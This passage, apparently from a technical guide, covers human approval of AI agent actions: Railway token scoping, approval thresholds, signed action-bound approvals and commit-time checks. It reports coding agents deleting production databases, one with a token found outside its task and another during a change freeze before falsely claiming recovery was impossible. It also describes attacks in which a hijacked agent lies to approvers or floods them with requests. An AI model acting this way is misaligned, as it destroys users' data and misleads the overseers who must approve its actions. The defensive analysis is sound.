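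This rule is sensible but weakly enforced. The agent runs under the user's account, so the operating system would generally let it write to the settings. The prompt for the user's approval comes from the coding agent's own permission mechanism. If the user approves a script for some other purpose, the script might change the settings without another prompt. Making those files read-only in the sandbox, or keeping the policy on a machine the agent cannot reach, would be safer. Thareja and colleagues report case studies in which the approvals worked as designed, but no attempts to defeat them. So far, Studio has been used mainly by its developers and their collaborators.

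Approvals need the same protection as settings. In Agenra's design, an agent may request an action but may not change the policy or issue an approval. Without that separation, an agent could supply the second signature itself.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have published separate accounts of the incident.

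In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know the token could also delete volumes.

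A single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume. The deletion required no confirmation, and Crane says it took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the latest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

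When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But the rules did not stop the deletion, and Crane rightly concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

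Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the token was valid, so the API carried out the request as it would for any automated script. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest of Railway's options. Customers could also create tokens for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. He admits Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

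Crane maintains that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab's list contradicts this, because workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act. But he does not say that they limit what it can do there, so a project token for managing PocketOS's live domains might still have been able to delete its live database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

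The two accounts also differ on the backups. According to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. Crane says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have commented.

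Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had run into this difference before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. This is a failure of complete mediation, since the safeguard did not cover the route that programs used.

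After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, calls the new behaviour a soft delete, and Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting backups. The agent can still request a deletion, but Railway commits it two days later, and somebody can cancel it until then. Railway enforces the delay at the resource, so it applies equally to an agent, a faulty script and a thief with a stolen token.

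Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway server that issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent could still go rogue, despite his claim that the fixed set makes this impossible. It can use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or it could ignore the server and use any older token it finds on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS did. Deleting old tokens or keeping them out of the sandbox therefore matters as much as issuing better ones.

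The 48-hour window helps only if somebody notices the loss in time, and it covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command removed data inside a database but left the volume in place. Someone replied that this scenario was different and lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case.

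## Which actions should need a second signature

The invoice agent would save the company little work if a colleague had to sign every payment. Rule 3 of its policy therefore requires a second signature only for payments above 1,000 euros, but the amount alone is a poor guide to how much damage an action can do.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Agents have misjudged reversibility in both directions. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. According to the UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build*, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database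 during a change freeze in July 2025, then wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible. The data was restored from saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026).

### Five tests

The most important test is whether the company can undo the action's effect. It can quickly restore an earlier version of a document, but it may not recover a transfer once the recipient has moved the money. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), one person's working draft for an internet standard, counts an action as reversible only if the company has registered a way to reverse it. The reversal must pass the same policy checks as any other action. Saha also warns against relying on a reversal that depends on somebody outside the company's control, such as a supplier who would have to send the money back.

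Size covers the number of records or recipients as well as the amount of money. An effect outside the company, such as a payment or an email, is harder to correct because the company no longer controls it. A change to permissions may do no harm itself but can allow many later actions. A new recipient matters because the company has no past payments to compare with, and because a false invoice often directs money to an account the company has never paid.

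Suppose the company also lets the agent edit draft payments and email suppliers. The tests then give these results for six actions:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Leaves the company? | Changes permissions? | New recipient? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft payment | Yes | No | No | No | Allow |
| Email a known supplier about a discrepancy | No | Yes | No | No | Allow |
| Pay a known supplier 600 euros | Only with the supplier's help | Yes | No | No | Allow |
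| Pay a known supplier 4,800 euros | Only with the supplier's help | Yes | No | No | Ask |
| Pay a new supplier 600 euros | Probably not, if the supplier is fake | Yes | No | Yes | Ask |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

The policy needs another ask rule for the new supplier, because rule 3 checks only the amount. The policy already denies the change to the payment limit, since no permit rule covers it. This matches the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

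The 600-euro payment to a known supplier goes ahead even though the company may not be able to reverse it. Saha's draft is unclear about such cases. Its summary rules out any irreversible action without approval, but the detailed rule covers only actions that run without a budget. The detailed rule therefore seems to allow small payments within a budget, which is the more practical reading.

### When a review is worth its cost

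The tests leave open where to draw the line between 600 and 4,800 euros. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the approver notices, L the loss if a wrong action takes effect, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the company loses p × L per action on average. A review prevents a share q of that loss, so the company should ask when

p × q × L > c

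Suppose that one payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002) and the approver notices half of the wrong ones (q = 0.5). A review takes three minutes of a colleague's time at 40 euros an hour, so c is 2 euros. Reviewing the 4,800-euro payment saves 0.002 × 0.5 × 4,800 = 4.80 euros on average, which is more than c, so the company should ask for a review. If a wrong edit to a draft costs 20 euros to fix, a review saves only 0.02 euros on average, so the company should not ask for one.

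The five tests help estimate these quantities. Size and irreversibility raise L, while a new recipient mainly raises p. If a first payment to a new supplier is ten times as likely to be wrong as one to a known supplier, reviewing a 600-euro payment is worthwhile for the new supplier, where it saves 6 euros, but not for the known supplier, where it saves 0.60 euros.

If p is 0.002, a review is worth its cost for payments above 2,000 euros. The company's threshold of 1,000 euros would be right if p were 0.004, and few companies will know p that precisely. The 19.2% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured would be far too high an estimate of p for routine invoices. A company could get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its own agent's payments.

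The formula uses only the average loss. It gives the same result for a 1-in-500 chance of losing 4,800 euros as for a 1-in-500,000 chance of losing 4.8 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss should ask for a second signature even when the formula does not justify one. The cost c should also include the harm from delaying or wrongly rejecting good payments, which may exceed the reviewer's wages.

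### Why asking more often can catch less

Approvers become less likely to notice errors as requests accumulate, because their attention declines. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports NIST's warning that people who face frequent requests may start approving them by reflex. NIST compares this to the fatigue of people who receive too many login prompts on their phones.

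Suppose the agent makes 50 payments of 4,800 euros and 950 payments of 400 euros each month. If a colleague reviews only the large ones, the reviews prevent 240 euros of losses on average and cost 100 euros. If the colleague reviews all 1,000 and q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the reviews prevent 124 euros of losses on average (48 on large payments and 76 on small ones) and cost 2,000 euros. The company pays twenty times as much to prevent about half the loss. Even if reviews were free, reviewing only the large payments would prevent more loss.

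Each extra request therefore takes the approver's attention away from other requests. Applying the policy's other rules first avoids wasting that attention, and Saha's draft forbids asking a person to approve an action whose arguments already violate the policy. It also recommends limiting the rate of requests and letting unanswered ones expire, because an agent could otherwise overwhelm the approver. @IT reports that NIST points to work on a "flight plan", a range of actions that somebody approves in advance. The agent can then act within that range without asking, and the system stops it if it leaves the range.

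### Running totals

An attacker who guesses the threshold can stay below it. Eight false invoices of 600 euros would take the same 4,800 euros as one large invoice, but none would need a second signature under rule 3. Even without an attacker, an agent whose large payment has been held up may split it to finish its task.

The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total as well as to each payment. If rule 3 counted everything the agent had paid a supplier over the past seven days, the second payment of 600 euros would bring the total to 1,200 and require a signature. The approver needs to see the earlier payment too, because the second one looks harmless alone. Another total across all suppliers would include payments to an attacker who sends invoices under several names.

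The time window should move continuously. If a daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend a full day's allowance just before midnight and another just after. A patient attacker can also stay within a daily limit by spreading payments over several weeks. Adding a monthly limit makes this harder.

Saha describes how to keep such totals accurate. Different tools draw on the same budget, so an agent can't get round the limit by issuing a refund instead of a payment. The software that makes the decision also reserves the amount before it permits the payment. Otherwise, two payments requested at the same moment could both be approved against the same remaining money. If a payment counts towards several budgets, the software checks them all before it reserves anything.

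Saha's draft releases a reservation if nobody reports a result before the deadline, so that abandoned requests do not use up the budget. The total could then be too low if a payment went through but the agent's software crashed before reporting it. Checking the bank's records before releasing the reservation would be safer.

Budgets can also count things other than money, such as deleted records. An agent that deletes customer records one at a time can empty a database as thoroughly as one that deletes them all in a single call.

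### Alternatives to a signature

A company can sometimes make an action less dangerous instead of reviewing it. If the bank could recover nine out of ten wrong payments in full, the average loss from a wrong 4,800-euro payment would be 480 euros. A review would then save only 0.48 euros on average, less than it costs.

**Soft deletion** hides data immediately but erases it later, as Railway now does with volumes. It is usually better than a second signature for a company's own data, because restoring a file is easy and nobody has to review the harmless deletions. Keeping the old version of an edited record works similarly. IT Brew describes a cleaning company where a second agent collects new records in a temporary store, so that an employee can undo an accidental overwrite. Neither method helps with a leak, because outsiders have already seen the data.

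**A delay** is useful when the company cannot reverse an action but somebody is likely to spot a mistake before it takes effect. The company could schedule a payment for the next day and notify the finance department, which can cancel it. But if nobody reads the notification, the payment goes ahead, whereas a payment that needs a signature stays blocked. A delay is therefore better when someone reliably checks the notifications and waiting does little harm.

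**Staged release** means applying a change to a few cases before the rest. If the agent has to email new payment terms to 3,000 suppliers, it could send 30 emails first and wait for replies. This works well for a large batch of similar actions whose errors show up quickly, but it can't help with a single payment.

A spending cap limits the total loss without anyone reviewing individual payments, so it suits frequent small ones. But it applies equally to good and bad payments, so a single mistake can still use up the whole allowance and leave legitimate payments waiting.

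A second signature is best for rare, large and irreversible actions, provided the approver has enough information to recognise a mistake. It is a poor choice in an emergency. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. The UT Austin lecture suggests a "break-glass" procedure instead of two-person approval, with stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards.

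### What laws and standards require

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), an organisation may not act on a match from certain biometric identification systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

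The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act shows that the exception applies where a second verification would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14(5) does not cover invoice payments. It requires two people in addition to the AI system, while the invoice company's procedure requires only one.

NIST's catalogue includes a control called dual authorisation, which requires two authorised individuals to approve a command. Each organisation decides which commands need it. The catalogue also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. "Individuals" appears to mean people, so having an agent prepare a payment and one colleague approve it might not satisfy the control.

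NIST's catalogue also lists dual authorisation for destroying backups and wiping storage media, and Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* reproduces an older version of a control for moving or deleting audit records. Deleting a backup or a log may cause no immediate loss, but it should need a second signature because it removes the means of repairing or investigating a later mistake. Another control, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, covers changes to selected parts of a system and requires two people with the skills to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

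NIST has not yet adapted these controls to agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses, but in October 2026 the only draft on the page was an outline for predictive AI, published that January. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), gives 2027 as the target for completing the series. NIST has published ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), one is to involve humans as the stakes rise, and NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

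The joint guidance from the national cyber agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well for those with high stakes. Its examples of actions that need human review include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a human has approved it. For identifying threats, the guidance refers readers to OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, and includes OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications among its resources.

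The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their advice on approving high-stakes actions. Taken literally, the restriction would probably rule out an agent that pays invoices, even if a colleague signed every payment.

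## How a two-party commit works, step by step

Rule 3 has held the 4,800-euro payment, and a colleague in the finance department now has to decide whether to approve it. If the software simply showed a message with an "Approve" button, the message might describe a different payment, the agent might change the payment after the click, or one click might release two payments. Preventing these errors takes a fixed procedure and a second party who is independent of the first.

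### Who counts as the second party

The party that proposes an action is not allowed to approve it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) makes this a condition of every approval and defines the approver as a named person who controls their own signing key.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an October preprint from the company Sports Vision AI, proposes a stricter test, that an approval should count only if someone who had taken over the agent still could not produce it. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails, because anyone who can write in that chat can give it. The paper cites a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked agents. One agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then checked again, but both answers came from the outsider who had requested the reset.

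A human approver is not always a second party either. Suppose a clerk starts the invoice agent, tells it what to pay and then approves its payments. The clerk can catch the agent's mistakes, but a dishonest clerk could tell it to pay a fake supplier and then approve the payment. A check that only compares the proposer's and approver's names would miss this. In Schrock's example, the proposer is "agent-recon-7" and the approver is a financial controller, and the names would differ even if the controller had started the agent. The company should record whom the agent is working for and bar that person, as well as the agent, from approving the payment.

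### Two parties, not two phases

In a two-party commit, the second party judges whether a transaction should happen, even if only one database is involved. Two-phase commit, a database procedure with a similar name, keeps records consistent when a transaction changes them on several machines. A coordinator checks whether each machine can save its part, and sends the command to save only if every machine confirms that it can. The procedure doesn't check whether the transaction should happen, so it would save a correctly formatted payment to a thief.

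Saha's protocol also has two phases, but for a different reason. The agent's software asks for permission before it acts and reports the result afterwards. Saha forbids combining the request and the report in one call, because the component that decides whether to grant permission would then have to wait for an action it does not control.

### A precedent in European payment rules

European payment rules already tie an approval to a particular payment. Under the European Commission's 2018 technical standards for remote payments, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, the code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both while entering it. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. An ordinary one-time code lacks this link, so a thief who tricks a customer into revealing it can use it for a different payment.

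Effect binding applies the same idea to agents by making each approval valid for only one exact action. The binding has to cover every argument, because many harmful actions involve no money. An email, for example, may be harmful only because of one extra recipient. In one of the preprint's simulations, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, and 6% when the approver saw every argument.

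### Fixing the exact payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test these ideas. It runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for carrying out actions, so the agent cannot pay without it. When the agent proposes a payment, the gateway rewrites the call in a standard form and stores it. A simplified version for the invoice might be:

`{"account":"DE-1234","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"2291","tool":"create_payment"}`

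The fields always appear in the same order, so the same payment always produces the same text. ASU's full version also records who is asking, in which session, and when the request expires. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any others. A call may have only one amount and one currency, so that the policy can't check one amount while the bank pays another.

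The gateway then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the stored text, with a standard function called SHA-256:

digest = SHA-256(standard form)

The digest has 64 characters, however long the call is. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two calls with the same digest. An approval of this digest therefore doesn't authorise a payment to another account.

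Both sides must write the call identically so that their digests match. Microsoft's approval software writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the format set by the common standard. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. A mismatch leads to a refusal, so it can block a good payment but can't release a bad one. Schrock's example avoids the problem by storing the amount as text.

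### Showing it to the approver

A person cannot read a digest, so the colleague needs a description of the payment in words. If the agent writes that description, it can call the payment "the usual supplier invoice" when the account belongs to somebody else. The colleague would then approve the wrong payment even though the digest was correct.

ASU therefore builds the description from the stored call, using code that the agent cannot change. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent emailing a report to the user's boss. The agent blind-copies an outside address and omits this from its otherwise accurate description. An approver who reads that description sees nothing wrong, but the title of the gateway's display lists both recipients.

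The display has to be clear as well as complete, and two different calls must never look the same. ASU marks invisible characters and shortened values so that nobody can hide part of an argument. It lists every recipient and account in the title and flags any that are new. It shows argument names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the display, so that the approver will not mistake them for the gateway's own labels.

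### Signing it

The colleague opens the display on a phone and approves with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone then uses its private key to sign a message that contains the digest, an approval number and a one-time number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing it requires the private key, so the agent cannot forge an approval.

The one-time number prevents an old approval from covering an identical request later. The expiry time prevents anyone from saving an approval to use weeks later. Schrock's example gives the approver 15 minutes. In his draft, a refusal is also signed, and it is final, so the agent cannot keep resubmitting the same request until it succeeds.

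These steps are secure only if the gateway has each key registered to the right person. An agent that could register its own key under the colleague's name could approve its own payments. ASU prevents this by requiring people to register their first key through a one-time link, which is sent by a route the agent doesn't control. Schrock adds that the company should control the list of keys itself, because a firm that runs the approval service could otherwise add a key of its own.

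### Paying once

After the approval, the agent sends the gateway only the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed. It then carries out its stored copy of the call. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, the gateway refuses. This prevents the agent from changing the payment after the colleague has signed.

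A single-use approval does not guarantee a single payment. The gateway may crash after sending the payment to the bank but before recording the reply, so its records don't show whether the payment went through. Saha forbids sending the payment again unless the software can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Otherwise, the software must report the result as unknown and leave the bank or a member of staff to resolve it. He also recommends giving the bank a reference number derived from the permission. If the bank receives the same reference twice, it can treat both requests as one payment.

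### Keeping a receipt

The gateway keeps the signed approval as a receipt. Without it, the company may not be able to show who approved a payment, or exactly what that person approved.

*ADR-132* (2026), a design record for the web publishing system TYPO3, describes software that lacked this protection. When the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. If it had failed closed, it would have stopped until the record was saved. The software also had two screens for approving actions, and only one checked that the reviewer had seen the current version.

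In Schrock's draft, a receipt contains the full action, every approver's signature, a record that the approval has been used, and proof that the receipt is in a log. An auditor can check it without contacting the company. In the first version, published in June, Schrock claimed that this check could confirm that a person had approved the action "exactly once". Schrock withdrew the claim in the August version because a receipt cannot show whether another system has accepted the same approval. Preventing reuse requires a shared online record. A receipt also does not prove that the payment went through or that the approver understood it.

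### Seven properties and three assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval should have:

| Property | What it means for the invoice payment |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot give, forge or reuse the colleague's approval |
| Effect binding | The approval covers this payment and no other |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and releases at most one payment |
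| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the stored payment |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the colleague's key signed this payment |
| Scope integrity | A standing grant covers only what the colleague agreed to |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by asking again and again |

They tested the design with Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds attacks that break them. The model treats the agent as an attacker who sees everything the gateway sends back and can send it any message. All 53 statements gave the expected result, including some that the researchers expected to fail. The proof that a person approved the exact action that took effect relies on three assumptions:

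1. The approver decides from the trusted display and not from the agent's explanation. Otherwise the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend.
2. Only the owner of a device can register a person's first key. Otherwise the agent can register its own.
3. The page that requests the signature is honest. The phone signs the digest but does not show what it stands for, so a dishonest page could display one payment and have the phone sign another.

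When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found the corresponding attack. The proof that an approval works only once depends on none of these assumptions. The first assumption is the weakest because it concerns how people behave, which no proof can establish. The proofs cover a model of ASU, not its roughly 5,600 lines of code, which could still contain mistakes.

### What each part adds

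Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with simpler kinds of approval to find out which parts of the design matter. They simulated both the human approvers and an agent under an attacker's control, using scripts for the agent.

Four of the attacks came after the approval. They changed the arguments, reused an approval, extended a standing grant to a new recipient, or redirected a link to a different file. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements the design correctly.

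The trusted display made attacks much less likely to succeed when the agent lied. In 609 cases built from AgentDojo, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time with the trusted display. In that 3%, the policy allowed the action without requiring approval. The display also helped language models that acted as approvers.

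The 3% is a best case because the simulated approver compared every detail with the task, which is more careful than any person would be. ASU also shows the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When a simulated approver believed that explanation, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, even with the trusted display. Removing the box cut the success rate to 5%. For payments, leaving out the explanation seems safer, since the colleague can look at the invoice instead.

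Using a separate phone had no measurable benefit in the experiments. A trusted display on the agent's own machine, with no phone or signature, gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because the display version did not offer standing grants. However, none of the attacks tampered with the machine's screen, so the experiments could not have shown the phone's main benefit, which is protecting the approval if an attacker takes over the agent's machine. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check the approval later.

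### How existing software handles approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software packages for building and running agents. They ran test programs against nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They did not audit commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

Effect binding was measurable in eight of the runtimes. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed. Google's Agent Development Kit passed in part: it resisted every mismatched approval, but someone able to edit its saved sessions could change the arguments. In the four that failed, another program or a later step could change the action between approval and execution. Storing the approved call and executing only that copy would have prevented this.

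In five cases, an approval worked only once during a normal run but could work again if somebody restored an earlier saved state. A one-time number recorded outside the run would have prevented the second use. The researchers could check for limits on the number of requests within a run in seven runtimes. None had such a limit, and in five of them a single turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, down from 100% without them.

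Software can pass the binding test and still mislead the approver. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, passed because the arguments stay on the tool's server, but its approval form shows whatever text the server sends. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went ahead after the user accepted. The MCP specification already includes an instruction for developers to handle sensitive requests another way.

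These results apply to the approval features as supplied. A team can add its own display, storage and limits, but turning on the approval step does not provide them.

### Three other designs

ASU is not the first design to tie an approval to an exact action. Microsoft, Google and Schrock each have one.

Microsoft includes approval workflows in its Agent Governance Toolkit to counter agents that exploit people's trust. Kodathala and colleagues tested the toolkit's action-bound approvals and judged them the strongest design other than their own. The digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's output cannot count as a human approval. But the approver does not sign the action, and the company using the toolkit must provide the display and limit the requests itself. The toolkit accepted 50 pending requests in the test.

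Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed for purchases. The buyer sees the contents of a shopping cart on a trusted screen, then signs a "mandate" for them. A buyer who will be absent can instead sign an open mandate with limits. In the tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to use a mandate for a different payment. Its sample display was weaker because two merchants could look the same to the buyer. The display showed a name that the merchant had chosen, while the mandate was tied to the merchant's identification number.

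Schrock pays more attention to where the check takes place, and his draft defines three classes. In the strongest, the system that holds the money or data checks the signatures before it acts. In the second, a gateway checks them, and anyone who controls the gateway's code can bypass the check. In the weakest, the software only produces records. Each receipt must state its class so a company cannot present a record as a safeguard. Schrock admits his reference software does not yet include this statement.

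| Design | Tied to the exact action? | Signed with the approver's own key? | Who provides the display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | Yes | Yes | The gateway |
| Microsoft's approvals | Yes | No | The company using the toolkit |
| AP2 | Yes | Yes | The developer, with a sample from Google |
| Schrock's draft | Yes | Yes, in the recommended form | The approver's signing software |

A bank that adopted the strongest class would protect the invoice company better than a gateway could, because the agent could not pay by any other route. No bank has to adopt that class. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, lists Schrock's draft as an individual submission and has not adopted it.

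### Standing grants

If the same supplier sends an invoice for 4,800 euros every month, the colleague may not want to sign each payment. A standing grant would make that unnecessary, but it weakens effect binding because the colleague approves payments that do not yet exist. How much weaker the binding becomes depends on what the grant leaves unspecified.

ASU offers an "allow similar" option when somebody approves an action. The gateway, not the agent, writes the resulting grant, and the approver's signature covers its limits. Every argument stays fixed except the amount, which has a cap, and free text, which has a maximum length. The recipient and the account can never change. The grant also limits the number of payments and their total, expires after a set time, and covers only one tool in one session. It cannot override the policy's running totals, so by default ASU still requires a fresh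 approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

In the simulations, grants helped attentive approvers and harmed careless ones. One attack was an attempt to send something to a recipient the user had not approved. Without grants, it succeeded 20% of the time against an approver who read the display but sometimes missed a detail, and grants reduced this to zero. Against an approver who approved 30% of requests without reading them, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions. An approver therefore needs to check a request for a grant more carefully than a request for a single payment.

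A grant that lasts one session is no use for monthly invoices. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an experimental draft, describes longer-lasting grants with a budget. Creating such a grant is itself an action that needs approval. The grant states which actions it covers, how much the agent may spend and when it expires. For example, the company could allow three payments to one supplier's account, totalling up to 15,000 euros, before the end of the year.

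The signed grant cannot keep track of spending, since the agent could present the same document many times. A shared record has to do that:

remaining = total − spent − reserved

The software reserves the money before each payment and counts it as spent afterwards. If the grant allows 15,000 euros in total, and the agent has made one payment of 4,800 euros and has another of the same amount in progress, 5,400 euros remain. Every system that accepts the grant must use the same record of reserved and spent money, or two servers could each spend the full 15,000.

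If it is unclear whether a payment went through, Schrock's draft counts the money as spent. The money goes back into the budget only with proof that the payment never reached the point where it could have taken effect. This is safer than Saha's rule of releasing a reservation at its deadline, but it may hold up a legitimate payment.

An agent may also pass part of its grant to another agent. The second grant must not cover more actions or last longer than the first. Its budget comes out of the first agent's budget, so an agent with 5,400 euros left cannot give the same 5,400 euros to several agents.

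## When authority changes between approval and execution

At 10:00 the colleague signs an approval for the payment of 4,800 euros to account DE-1234. At 10:05 the supplier phones to say that criminals have taken over that account, and a clerk enters a new number in the supplier's record. At 10:10 the agent presents the approval, and the gateway sends the money to DE-1234. The payment was exactly the one the colleague signed, so effect binding worked, and the approval was unexpired and unused. But the approval relied on DE-1234 being safe to pay, which was no longer true. The money would also have gone out if the colleague had withdrawn the approval at 10:05 and the gateway had not checked it again before paying.

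Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks something, the situation changes, and the program acts on the old result. The error predates AI agents. Jenkins (2024), whose software automatically builds and tests programs, disclosed that users could rerun an old build after somebody had revoked the approval for its script, because the software did not check the approval again. The fixed version checks again and refuses to rerun a build if its script is no longer approved.

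Agents make the gap longer and more common because the model has to process each result before it makes the next call. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call assumed that what an earlier call had read was still true. That assumption makes an error or an attack possible, but the 56 tasks are not cases of successful attacks.

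Lilienthal and Hong also tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced risky plans only from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Combining two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. But a tool cannot combine a payment with a decision a colleague made ten minutes earlier. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on the problem, Lilienthal and Hong's and a study of browser agents that act on web pages that have since changed. Several more have appeared since the survey.

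### Seventeen flaws in deployed agents

The most detailed of these is *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint first posted that July. It collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something its approval did not cover, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw.

In five of the 17 cases, the approval remained in effect after authority had changed. GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes one of them. OpenClaw queued actions and did not check them against the current policy at delivery, so an action could run even if the operator had tightened the rules after it was queued.

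In the other 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the product did, and nothing had changed between approval and execution. In one case, a user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but Claude Code could install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

The approval was still in force in those 12 cases, so checking it again would not have helped. They needed effect binding, while the other five needed a fresh check. The split is weak evidence of how common each kind of flaw is, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro did the sorting.

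### What must hold at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, covers both kinds. The service that makes the change must find one complete justification for it at the moment of commit. A justification can have five parts:

| Part | What it requires | How the invoice payment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval is still in force | The colleague has withdrawn it |
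| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier has lost control of DE-1234 |
| Completed dependencies | Every earlier step it relies on has finished | Nobody has confirmed that the goods arrived |
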